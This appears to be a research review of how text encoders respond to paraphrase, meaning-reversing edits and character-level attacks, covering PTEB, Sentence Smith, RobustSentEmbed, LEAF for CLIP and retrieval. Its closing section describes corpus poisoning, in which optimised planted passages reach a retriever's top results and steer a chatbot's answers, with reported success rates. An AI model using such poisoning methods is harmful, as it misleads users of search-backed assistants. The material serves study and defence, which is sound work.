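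This works only if the invalid share is the same for each encoder. An attack might succeed on 750 of 1,000 texts with one encoder, 150 times through a fair paraphrase and 600 times through an edit that changes the meaning. A second encoder might resist 370 of the edits that change the meaning but none of the paraphrases, which would cut the total to 380. The attack's success rate would fall by about half, but the second encoder would be no safer against paraphrase and would be worse at noticing changes in meaning. In the CLINE study, FreeLB made classifiers worse in this way.

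The published scores are only a weak test of whether RobustSentEmbed gained mainly by ignoring changes in meaning. If it did, its advantage should be largest under the attacks with the worst edits. Compared with SimCSE, it lowers the success rate by similar amounts for TextFooler (49%) and BAE (51%), although people gave the original label to 86% of TextFooler's texts and only 55% of BAE's. This is some evidence against that explanation when edits are judged by whether they preserve the label. By the stricter standard of preserved meaning, nearly all the edits fail under every attack, so the attacks differ too little for the comparison to be useful.

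The comparison also doesn't show how the encoders would rank under fair attacks. TFAdjusted succeeds against ordinary BERT in only 5% to 15% of cases, and embedding-space training may not address the remaining errors. Rafiei Asl and colleagues ran no attack with limits as strict as TFAdjusted's, although it was already available when they tested RobustSentEmbed. Running it on the same three encoders would show how much of RobustSentEmbed's advantage remains when most edits preserve meaning.

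## PTEB and Sentence Smith, tests of paraphrase and of changed meaning

In the sentence "The drug is safe for children", changing "children" to "kids" keeps the meaning, while changing "safe" to "unsafe" reverses it. Both edits replace a single word, but a good encoder's embedding should barely change after the first and should change noticeably after the second. A robust encoder therefore needs both invariance to wording and sensitivity to meaning. Attacks like TextFooler are designed to test only the invariance.

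*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) puts the two demands into one formula. For a text $x$, let $G_{\text{inv}}(x)$ be a finite list of edits that keep the meaning and $G_{\text{sig}}(x)$ a list of edits that change it. With embeddings $E$ of length one, define

$$R_{\text{inv}}^2=\max_{x'\in G_{\text{inv}}(x)}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2,\qquad R_{\text{sig}}^2=\min_{x'\in G_{\text{sig}}(x)}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2$$

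The gap $\Delta^2=R_{\text{sig}}^2-R_{\text{inv}}^2$ is positive if every change of meaning on the list moves the embedding further than any harmless edit does. The gap is zero for an encoder that gives every text the same vector.

Suppose the "kids" version has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original and the "unsafe" version has 0.95. The squared distances are 0.06 and 0.10, a gap of 0.04. If a training method then halves both squared distances, the two versions keep their order, but their similarities rise to 0.985 and 0.975. A duplicate filter with a cutoff of 0.96 would have matched only the "kids" version before training, but would match both afterward.

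### PTEB: benchmark texts in new words

Developers usually compare encoders on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. It scores models on public datasets for classification, clustering, search, STS and other tasks, and ranks them on a leaderboard. Because the test texts are fixed and public, developers may train on some of them, knowingly or not, or focus on the kinds of text in the benchmark. Either can raise a model's score without improving the model as much on other texts.

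Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, got around this by having a language model paraphrase the test texts each time the test runs. To choose the model, they first had three open-weight language models rate the similarity of sentence pairs from nine English STS datasets. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, agreed best with the human ratings. Gemma then rated paraphrases by all three models on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemma's own paraphrases averaged slightly lower than those of the other two models (4.26, against 4.44 and 4.39), but they changed more of the words and took less time to produce, so Frank and Afli also used Gemma as the paraphraser. Three other language models rated Gemma's paraphrases between 4.22 and 4.68, so the high score was not simply due to Gemma rating its own output.

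In the test itself, the encoder embeds the paraphrases, and PTEB scores the results against the original labels using the usual MTEB measure. In search tasks, Gemma rewords only the queries because the document collections are too large. Frank and Afli repeated each test six times with different random seeds.

People also rated 50 paraphrases in each of eight languages, with two ratings per paraphrase. The average rating was 4.05 out of 5, and every language's average passed the minimum of 3 set in advance. But only 70% of the Hausa paraphrases and 84% of the French and Swahili ones reached 3. English was not one of the eight languages, so the English results rely on the judgement of language models.

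Frank and Afli tested five encoders on English datasets for seven tasks. Scores fell by 2.72 points on average. They fell most, by 5.79 points, in sorting bank customers' messages by topic, perhaps because that task depends on keywords that a paraphrase removes. STS fell by 3.90 points and search by 1.30. One encoder, EmbeddingGemma, lost only 0.15 points overall, but it started about 13 points behind the next-weakest model. A small drop therefore doesn't make an encoder a good choice unless its score is also high.

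On six datasets covering 25 languages, scores fell by an average of 1.21 points. Frank and Afli suggest that the larger fall in English may be a sign of overfitting to MTEB. But the English and multilingual comparisons share only one dataset, STS17. On that dataset, the largest encoder, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, lost 3.59 points in English and 3.11 in the multilingual version.

Larger encoders were not more robust to paraphrase. Frank and Afli compared three sizes of Qwen3 on STS:

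| Parameters | Original texts | Paraphrases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 81.42 | 77.19 | 4.23 |
| 4 billion | 84.26 | 78.72 | 5.54 |
| 8 billion | 84.90 | 79.87 | 5.03 |

The largest model still scores highest on paraphrases, but its lead over the smallest shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.7. The result comes from one model family on one type of task, so it may not hold elsewhere.

Some of the drop in all these scores probably comes from paraphrases that changed the meaning. The human similarity ratings are for the original sentence pairs, and a paraphrase rated 4.26 out of 5 has lost a little of its meaning. In a preliminary comparison of three paraphrasers, the ones that changed more words tended to lower scores more. But Gemma, which changed the most words, also got the lowest similarity rating, so the comparison can't separate an encoder's dependence on wording from changes in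 meaning.

### Sentence Smith: the same words with another meaning

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested sensitivity to changed meaning. This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared defences in 2021. Their program first parses a sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph whose nodes stand for things and events and whose links record who does what to whom. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph has a biting event with the snake as agent and the tiger as patient.

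The program then changes one element of the graph, for example by swapping the agent and the patient. A second language model turns the new graph back into text, in this case "The tiger bites the snake". This is a foil, a sentence that looks like the original but means something else. A true paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", may look much less like the original.

The last step removes failed foils. A natural language inference model compares each foil with its original, and the program keeps only foils that the model labels a contradiction with more than 90% confidence. For example, one edit changed "I'm happy that things are going so well" to "Happy things are going so well". The model gave a 96.2% probability that the original entails the edited sentence, so the program discarded it.

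Li, Michail and colleagues made 1,737 foils from PAWS, a set of paraphrases with nearly the same words, and 11,456 from GPTP, a set of paraphrases by ChatGPT that share far fewer words with the originals. Two people checked 100 foils from each set and found that 98% to 100% had a different meaning. They also judged 34% to 45% less fluent than the originals. An encoder may place such a foil far from the original because of its odd wording, which would make the test easier than one with natural sentences.

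Each test item has an original $s$, a paraphrase $p$ and a foil $f$. Triplet accuracy is the share of items for which the encoder places the paraphrase closer than the foil:

$$\mathrm{TACC}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(s,p,f)\in T}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(s,p)>\mathrm{sim}(s,f)\big]$$

A second measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen foil pair, even if they come from different items. Suppose the paraphrase and foil have similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 in one item and 0.70 and 0.65 in another. Triplet accuracy is 100%, but AUC is 0.75 because the first foil (0.85) has a higher similarity than the second paraphrase (0.70). No single cutoff would therefore separate paraphrases from foils. The final score is the harmonic mean of triplet accuracy and AUC.

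Of 29 encoders, sentence-t5-large did best, scoring 0.95 on PAWS and 0.80 on GPTP, but it ranked only 16th among the same models on MTEB. The encoder cde-small-v1, which in October 2024 led MTEB's ranking of models with fewer than 400 million parameters, came 19th in the results tables and 20th in the text. On GPTP it placed the paraphrase closer in 57% of items, where guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.54, so a high MTEB rank only weakly indicates whether an encoder can detect a reversal.

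### Which edits fool encoders

Li, Michail and colleagues also report a percentage for each type of edit, such as 29.17% for negation. These are most likely shares of all errors, since the five figures add up to 99.99% and the text describes hypernym edits as "accounting for about 9% of embedding model confusions". The caption, however, describes them as the percentage of cases in which a type of foil confuses an encoder, which sounds like an error rate. A common type of foil will have a large share of the errors even if encoders handle it well, so the table corrects for this by dividing each type's share of errors by its share of foils. It uses the shares of foils in GPTP, which supplied 87% of them.

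| Edit | Example | Reported figure (%) | Share of GPTP foils (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The drug is not safe for children | 29.17 | 36.5 | 0.80 |
| Antonym | The drug is dangerous for children | 30.96 | 30.4 | 1.02 |
| Hypernym (broader term) | The substance is safe for children | 8.69 | 8.2 | 1.06 |
| Detail removed | The drug is safe | 10.33 | 9.6 | 1.08 |
| Roles swapped | Children are safe for the drug | 20.84 | 15.3 | 1.36 |

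On this reading, negation is the easiest of the five edits and swapped roles the hardest. The 29 encoders misranked about 42% of GPTP items on average, so the ratios imply error rates of roughly 33% for negation and 57% for swapped roles. This contradicts the conclusion of Li, Michail and colleagues that encoders handle negation and antonyms worst.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by some of the same researchers, supports the corrected order and extends the method to more than 275 languages. It tests whether an encoder places the translation of an English sentence closer to the original or to its foil. Negation was the easiest of four edits on all three datasets. Larger encoders built from generative language models did no better than smaller ones. Longer texts were harder. On one dataset, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although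 each foil changes only one sentence.

### Both properties in one encoder

An encoder may misrank a Sentence Smith item because it is insensitive to the change in meaning or because it is too sensitive to the paraphrase's new words. These causes can't be distinguished from the score, because the foil usually shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated them by writing four versions of each of 20 sentences, one for each combination of same or changed meaning and high or low word overlap. He tested nine configurations of current encoders on two tasks.

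When Frias compared reversals that kept most of the words with agreements that replaced nearly all of them, AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, meaning that every reversal was scored as more similar to the original than any agreement. With word overlap held equal, AUC for the same encoders ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases. Some encoders evidently represent the change in meaning, but their larger response to wording hides it.

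Each cell of Frias's design has only ten pairs, so the exact values are uncertain. His audit of a working system is easier to interpret. The system was supposed to flag rewritten instructions with a similarity below 0.60, but it approved all 56 changes of meaning in the test, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.9608.

*Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested classifiers on PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS in which paired sentences share the same words but may differ in meaning. Even with 49,000 training pairs, classifiers that compared two separately computed embeddings did worse than one that used a model's internal values after it had read both sentences together. Many PAWS pairs differ in word order, much like the swapped roles that encoders handle worst in Sentence Smith. This may explain why these results are less encouraging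 than those for Frias's one-word reversals.

Two other studies compare harmless and meaning-changing edits in the same encoder. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) inserted either an article or the word "not" at random places in a sentence and measured how much the two sets of similarities to the original sentences overlapped, from 0 to 1. On short descriptions of skills, a Dutch BERT model had an overlap of only 0.02, and the negated versions were further from the originals. FastText, an older method, placed the negated versions closer to the originals than the versions with an added article. Random insertion often breaks the grammar, so these sentences are also unlike what people normally write.

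*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tests encoders on long documents. An encoder passes the test for a document if it places a version with harmless changes closest to the original, a summary second, and a version with changed meaning last. Five commercial encoders passed for 1.1% to 31.9% of documents. A simple measure based on counting character edits passed for 33.3%, and random ordering would pass for about 17%. However, an encoder that ranks the version with changed meaning above the summary isn't clearly wrong, because a long report with some negated sentences still contains details that its summary leaves out.

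### Whether perturbation training blunts sensitivity

PTEB, Sentence Smith, ALEE and SAGE do not include RobustSentEmbed among their encoders, but its training may plausibly make an encoder less sensitive to meaning. Rafiei Asl and colleagues train the sentence embedding to change little when the token vectors move within a norm ball, a region defined only by distance. Suppose the vector for "unsafe" lies 0.2 from the vector for "safe", and the vector for "harmless" lies 0.3 from it. A ball of radius 0.25 around "safe" then contains "unsafe" but not "harmless", so training within it would teach the encoder to ignore the difference between "safe" and "unsafe".

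The argument depends on antonyms being about as close together as synonyms. This is well supported for word vectors learned from context, where "safe" and "unsafe" get similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason text encoders struggle with negation. It is also why TextFooler uses adjusted word vectors.

It also assumes that the training suppresses movement in directions that change the meaning. This is likely, because the search for perturbations looks for the direction that raises the contrastive loss fastest, and in an encoder that already responds strongly to meaning, that direction may well change the meaning. No published measurement shows which directions the search finds.

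The effect must then extend to real words, which is the weakest step in the argument. Apart from the random start, RobustSentEmbed's search moves each coordinate by only about 0.0025, and a real antonym probably lies further away. But the training did halve the success rate of many attacks that substitute real words. If its effect reaches synonyms outside the perturbation ball, it could reach antonyms there too.

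Finally, the rest of the training may not restore the lost sensitivity. RobustSentEmbed has no meaning-reversing negatives like those in CLINE, although replaced-token detection may offset some or all of the loss.

The best evidence for such a trade-off comes from classifiers. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested BERT models for natural language inference with synonym and antonym attacks. A synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes when it shouldn't. An antonym attack succeeds if the prediction stays the same even though the right answer has probably changed. Lower success rates are better for both.

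| Training | Synonym attack success (%) | Antonym attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.63 | 57.48 |
| SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 10.61 | 63.33 |
| A2T (adversarial synonym swaps) | 21.67 | 56.51 |
| Balanced (synonyms pulled close, antonyms pushed away) | 25.70 | 34.25 |

SAFER gave the strongest protection against synonym swaps but made the model worse at detecting antonyms. With RoBERTa, the antonym rate rose even more, from 55.86% to 67.15%. A2T cut the synonym rate by about 40% with almost no change in the antonym rate, so a model can become more robust to synonyms without becoming much less sensitive to antonyms. Chen and colleagues' own method, which adds a contrastive loss with antonym edits as negatives, improved both robustness to synonyms and sensitivity to antonyms.

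These methods swap real words, whereas RobustSentEmbed perturbs vectors. FreeLB, which is closer to RobustSentEmbed, lowered BERT's accuracy on small changes of meaning by 1.6 points in the CLINE experiments. RobustSentEmbed could plausibly lose some sensitivity to such changes too, though perhaps only a little. Further training could probably restore that sensitivity, since *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that training on negation examples from a language model greatly improved scores on negation tests and left general scores about the same.

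### A direct test on RobustSentEmbed

The published attack and similarity tests of RobustSentEmbed have no separate measure for edits that change the meaning. A direct test could borrow Frias's design and use four versions of each sentence, which people would check before use:

| | Most words kept | Most words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The drug is safe for kids | Kids can take this medicine without risk |
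| Changed meaning | The drug is unsafe for children | This medicine could harm kids |

The test should compare frozen embeddings from SimCSE, the full RobustSentEmbed, a version without perturbations and a version without replaced-token detection, all built on BERT-base and trained for the same number of epochs. It would report each encoder's average distance for each kind of edit and its AUC within each column of the table. If harmless edits move RobustSentEmbed's embeddings less than SimCSE's and its AUC is at least as high, its training has made it selectively invariant. If its AUC is lower, the training has made it less sensitive to changes in meaning. The version without replaced-token detection would show how much that task helps.

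AUC doesn't change when all distances shrink in proportion, so the test should also count how many sentences with reversed meaning pass a fixed cutoff, like the one a duplicate filter uses. Such errors also matter to fact-checkers, who have to tell a negated claim from a reworded one.

Sentence Smith's foils could supplement the four-way set. With 11,456 GPTP items, the standard error of triplet accuracy is about half a percentage point, and differences between training runs would matter more. Training each of the four encoders three times would take one or two days of computing, based on the two to four hours per run that Rafiei Asl and colleagues report.

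## LEAF, a text encoder trained on altered characters

LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning) trains an encoder on edited text instead of the numerical perturbations that RobustSentEmbed uses. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (June 2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues designed LEAF for the text encoder of CLIP, which places texts and images in one vector space.

### CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. An image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $u_i$, and a text encoder turns its caption into a vector $v_i$ of the same length. The image and its caption form the positive pair, and the loss is the contrastive loss of SimCSE applied in both directions:

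$$-\frac12\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first part picks the right caption for an image and the second picks the right image for a caption. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each choice has 32,767 wrong answers.

An image search engine can return the stored images whose vectors are most similar to a written query's vector. CLIP can also classify images without further training by comparing their embeddings with those of phrases such as "a photo of a bear". The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder to encode its prompts, and its successor SDXL uses two CLIP text encoders. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) still lists CLIP among the core text encoders of modern image generators, alongside the language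 model T5.

All of these uses depend on how the text encoder embeds a few words, and a typing error can change that embedding a lot. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for the most damaging one-character change to a caption, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited captions fell to 0.56 on average. With two-character changes, it fell to 0.33.

### A fixed target instead of negatives

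LEAF borrows its objective from FARE, a 2024 method for making CLIP's image encoder robust. It keeps a frozen copy of the original text encoder, $f_{\text{CLIP}}$, and trains a second copy, $f_\theta$, to minimise

$$\sum_i\ \max_{S_i'}\ \big\|f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\|_2^2\qquad\text{with } d_{\text{Lev}}(S_i,S_i')\le k,\quad S_i'\in C(S_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is a clean text and $S_i'$ is an edited one. The Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, and $C(S_i)$ is the set of permitted edits. The new encoder should give the worst permitted misspelling of a text the same vector that the old encoder gave the correct spelling.

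This is a min-max problem like the one Mądry and colleagues posed, but the loss is a squared distance and needs no labels, images or negatives. The fixed targets, rather than negatives, prevent collapse. They are already spread out, so an encoder that gave every text the same vector would be far from most of them.

The fixed target also keeps the new encoder compatible with systems that used the old one. A search engine can keep using its stored image vectors, and a generator needs no retraining. The new embeddings don't exactly match the old ones, though. For the CLIP model ViT-L/14, the squared distance between the old and new embeddings of an unedited news text was 6.8. By the same measure, the worst single-character edit moved the old encoder's embedding by 58.4, while the new encoder placed the edited text 23.6 from the old embedding of the unedited text.

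However, LEAF cannot improve on how the original encoder represents meaning. If CLIP gives "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" nearly the same vector, the loss trains the new encoder to do the same. It also trains the new encoder to keep paraphrases far apart if CLIP places them far apart.

### Finding a damaging edit

A text of $m$ characters has $2m+1$ places for an edit, namely the characters themselves and the gaps before, between and after them. A caption of 100 characters has 201 places. With an alphabet of about 100 characters that makes some 20,000 possible edits, too many to try at every training step. LEAF samples them in two stages:

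1. It picks 50 places at random and makes 50 versions of the caption, each with a space in one of those places. The encoder processes all of them, and LEAF keeps the place where the space did the most damage.
2. It tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest from its target.

LEAF computes 100 encodings per caption, regardless of the caption's length. A batch of 128 captions therefore takes two passes of 6,400 texts each, which suits graphics processors. If $k$ is 2, LEAF repeats both stages on the edited caption.

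The alternative was to train with Charmer, a stronger attack that some of the same researchers had introduced in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). Charmer tests every place in the text, so it takes longer on longer texts. On a small CLIP model, the full version took 118 seconds to attack a batch, a reduced version took 15, and LEAF took 3.2. After one epoch of training, accuracy under attack was between 59.8% and 60.2% for all three. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe LEAF as an order of magnitude faster than the quickest Charmer variant. By their timings, it was about 5 times as fast with 50 candidates and about 8 times as fast with 20, though using 20 lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points.

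The final training runs for 30 epochs on 80,000 captions, or 18,750 batches. At the speeds measured on the small model, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and 26 days with full Charmer.

### Keeping "bear" apart from "beer"

Changing a single character can change the meaning of a text. Without restrictions, the attack turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the image generator correctly drew what the new words described. LEAF therefore permits only edits that create no new English words, a rule taken from earlier work on image generation. The algorithm printed in the paper is stricter and accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of English words in the text. The rule depends on a dictionary and sometimes fails, as when "surf" became "smurf".

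The next table shows the effect of the rule. AG-News contains news items on four topics. CLIP classifies each item by comparing its embedding with those of four pictures, one per topic. The attack, Charmer, may change one character and does not have to follow the rule. ImageNet accuracy measures how well the text encoder still distinguishes 1,000 class names. All the models are ViT-L/14 with a FARE image encoder.

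| Edits used in training | AG-News, clean (%) | AG-News, attacked (%) | ImageNet, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 44.5 | 74.7 |
| Random, with the rule | 78.2 | 54.4 | 74.7 |
| 50 candidates, with the rule | 78.0 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Random, no rule | 78.7 | 57.6 | 74.7 |
| 50 candidates, no rule | 78.2 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| 50 candidates, two characters, no rule | 78.0 | 67.8 | 53.3 |

Training without the rule gives slightly better results on AG-News, where even the clean scores don't reveal a problem. On ImageNet, it lowers the score by 9 points with one altered character and by 21 with two. This happens because, if "beer" is a permitted misspelling of "bear", the training objective pulls the embedding of "beer" towards the old embedding of "bear", while captions about beer pull it back, so it ends up in between. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the embeddings of ten ImageNet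 class names moved closer together as the unrestricted attack grew stronger. Synonym training caused the same loss of sensitivity in experiments by Chen and colleagues, but here a simple rule prevents most of it.

With the rule, random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points and the search over 50 candidates raised it by 18.7, so more than half of the gain needed no adversarial search. Random noise hardly helped the image classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues. Random character edits probably help more because even one altered word gives the tokenizer an unfamiliar sequence of pieces. Training on random typing errors looks like a sensible first step for a developer with little computing power.

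The full method cut the attack success rate from 43% to 19%. The protection also extends beyond the single edit used in training. When the attacker could change up to five characters, LEAF remained the most accurate of the models compared, while the original models' accuracy was close to zero from four characters on.

These models also had a robust image encoder, which accounts for part of the drop in accuracy on clean images. Replacing only the text encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 73.4% for ViT-L/14, but the drop was smaller for two larger models, at 0.2 points for ViT-H/14 and 1.5 points for ViT-g/14. Accuracy on attacked news text rose by 12 to 15 points for all three models.

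Another test uses no images, so it is closer to the ordinary use of sentence embeddings. The encoder compares each text with a short description of each class, such as "Positive Review".

| ViT-L/14, text encoder only | Original, clean (%) | Original, attacked (%) | LEAF, clean (%) | LEAF, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 54.8 | 17.9 | 53.5 | 34.7 |
| SST-2 | 60.3 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 24.1 |
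| IMDb | 54.0 | 24.9 | 51.5 | 44.9 |
| Yelp | 59.9 | 29.5 | 56.7 | 47.5 |

The gains are similar, at 17 to 21 points, and accuracy on clean text falls by 1 to 3 points. But CLIP classifies sentiment poorly. Guessing would score about 50% on the two-class IMDb reviews, so the IMDb result mostly shows that an almost useless classifier became more robust. The AG-News result is more informative because that dataset has four classes.

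### Image search, image generation and reading text back

For image search, the attack altered each query to make its embedding resemble that of an unrelated text, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The alterations followed the no-new-words rule. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the right image ranks first.

| Recall@1 on MS-COCO captions (%) | Clean | One character | Two characters |
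|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, original | 49.1 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| ViT-L/14, robust | 48.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 |
| ViT-H/14, original | 58.6 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| ViT-H/14, robust | 56.8 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| ViT-g/14, original | 60.6 | 47.9 | 37.5 |
| ViT-g/14, robust | 56.0 | 52.3 | 48.7 |

Changing two characters lowers the original encoders' scores by 18 to 23 points and the robust encoders' scores by 7 to 9. On clean queries, the robust encoders score 0.4 to 4.7 points lower than the originals, a difference that again includes the effect of the robust image encoder. Random edits also did well here, accounting for about 60% of the improvement for ViT-L/14 under the two-character attack.

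In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEAF raised the similarity between a caption and its worst one-character misspelling from 0.56 to 0.87, and from 0.33 to 0.73 for two characters. The pictures improved less. A separate CLIP model scored how well each picture matched the original caption, and changing two characters lowered that score from 31.5 to 23.0 with the original encoder and from 31.0 to 25.2 with LEAF. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion uses the vectors of all the tokens, while LEAF's loss constrains only the vector for the whole text, so keeping that vector stable may not be enough to keep the pictures stable.

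Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried to recover texts from their embeddings. They started from random tokens and adjusted them until their embedding matched that of a hidden caption. With ViT-L/14, the recovered text contained 34% of the caption's words for the original encoder and 46% for the robust one. With ViT-H/14, the share rose from 34% to 49%. The word order was still mostly wrong. They present the higher recovery rate as a gain in interpretability, since the embedding corresponds more closely to readable words, but it's a disadvantage for anyone who stores embeddings hoping to keep the texts private.

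### Synonyms, paraphrases and longer texts

Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out word-substitution attacks because, as Dyrmishi and colleagues had found, such attacks often change the meaning. Tran and Rossetto (2025) partly fill this gap in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*. They ran 190 video-search queries over about a million still frames, altered the queries, and measured how much the ranking changed. One of their seven models, which they call FARE2-H14, is the ViT-H/14 version of LEAF. The names of the models that Abad Rocamora and colleagues released confirm this.

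LEAF was one of the two steadiest models when the changes were typing errors, capital letters or punctuation. Synonyms, paraphrases and cutting a query down to its keywords still changed its rankings a great deal. Keywords leave out some of the query's content, so part of that change may be justified. The model least affected by rewording was EVA02-L14, whose text encoder is a large language model. LEAF's sensitivity to rewording is to be expected from its objective, because the target for each rewording comes from the original CLIP. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) found that such targets can disagree, with the same image ranking high for one correct caption and low for another in a CLIP-type encoder.

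Training against one kind of change can weaken a model against another. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP models whose image encoders were trained with FARE or a related method did worse than plain CLIP on difficult natural photographs and on objects with misleading written labels attached. This is a reason to test each kind of change separately, although the result concerns images and LEAF's text encoder showed no such drop in the video searches.

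The LEAF results support training on real edits, at least when the expected edits are misspellings. They do not show that real edits work better than numerical perturbations, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LEAF only with other ways of choosing characters. A fair comparison would train the same encoder both ways, as researchers have done to compare several training methods on one search encoder.

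LEAF's performance on longer text is another open question. LEAF was trained on image captions, and CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens, so most of a typical IMDb review is cut off. Changing a character after the cutoff can't affect the embedding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also did not test LEAF in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers questions from passages that an encoder has found. Those passages are often longer than a caption, and an attacker may be able to rewrite whole sentences in them.

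## Search engines and passages edited to rank higher

An attacker who can publish a web page or edit a wiki controls whole passages and doesn't need to preserve their meaning. The attacker usually wants to rank a passage above better ones so that people read it or a chatbot repeats it. In this setting, a robust encoder must keep the vectors of irrelevant texts away from those of queries, but the vector of an edited text can otherwise move freely.

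### How a retriever ranks passages

A retriever is an encoder used for search. It computes a vector for every passage in a collection ahead of time. When a query arrives, it encodes the query and returns the passages with the most similar vectors. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) gives the usual score as a dot product, where $E_q$ encodes queries and $E_p$ encodes passages:

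$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_q(q)^\top E_p(p)$$

Some retrievers use this score directly, and others use cosine similarity. Both kinds learn from a contrastive loss, usually with a question and a passage that answers it as the positive pair.

Anyone who adds a passage to the collection also adds a vector that competes for every future query. Adding passages designed to rank high is called corpus poisoning. It leaves the retriever and all the other passages unchanged. A single passage $a$ can target many queries at once, because its average score over $n$ queries equals its score against their average vector:

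$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_q(q_i)^\top E_p(a)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_q(q_i)\Big)^{\!\top}E_p(a)$$

A passage whose embedding is near the middle of a group of query embeddings scores well for most of those queries if the group is close together. Questions about one public figure are closer together than questions on all topics.

A passage can also score higher under the dot product because its vector is longer. Suppose the query vector has length 1. A relevant passage with a vector of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8, but an irrelevant one with a vector of length 3 and a cosine similarity of only 0.3 scores 0.9. Under cosine similarity, the relevant passage would score much higher than the irrelevant one.

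Many chatbots run a search before they answer and put the top few passages into the language model's prompt. A planted passage can then alter the answer without the user seeing it. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tried this on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, with the seven Harry Potter books as its collection. They added ten passages that contained a negative statement about Harry Potter and were optimised for the retriever, then asked 20 questions. Planted text reached the top three passages for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative. When they added the same statement without optimising it, the figures were 5% and 0%.

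Fact-checking systems that search for evidence have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), contaminating 3.1% to 7.4% of the evidence put adversarial text into up to 35.2% of the search results. The F1 score of the verdicts fell by up to 46.9%.

### Which retrievers proved most vulnerable

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) made the first broad measurements in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They planted 50-token passages in collections of millions and tested them on queries they had not used to create the passages. The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20 on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions.

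| Queries misled (%) | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on labelled searches | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

All four retrievers were trained with a contrastive loss, but Contriever, by far the most vulnerable, is the only one trained entirely on unlabelled text. Gupta and colleagues had found a similar difference between contrastive image networks trained with and without labels. With 500 planted passages, though, Zhong and colleagues misled every retriever in their main comparison on at least half of the queries. BM25, an older search method that matches words instead of vectors, was not misled on any query.

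Fixing part of the text in advance made the attack harder, but it still worked. When every planted passage had to begin with a false claim about government poisoning, the attack succeeded against Contriever on 11.7% of queries with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers against a stronger attack aimed at queries on one topic. On six of the nine, ten passages in a collection of 8.8 million were enough to reach the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries. The two versions of Contriever were again the weakest, with a single passage reaching the top ten for every query. Queries on mixed topics were much harder to target, and on most models even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of them.

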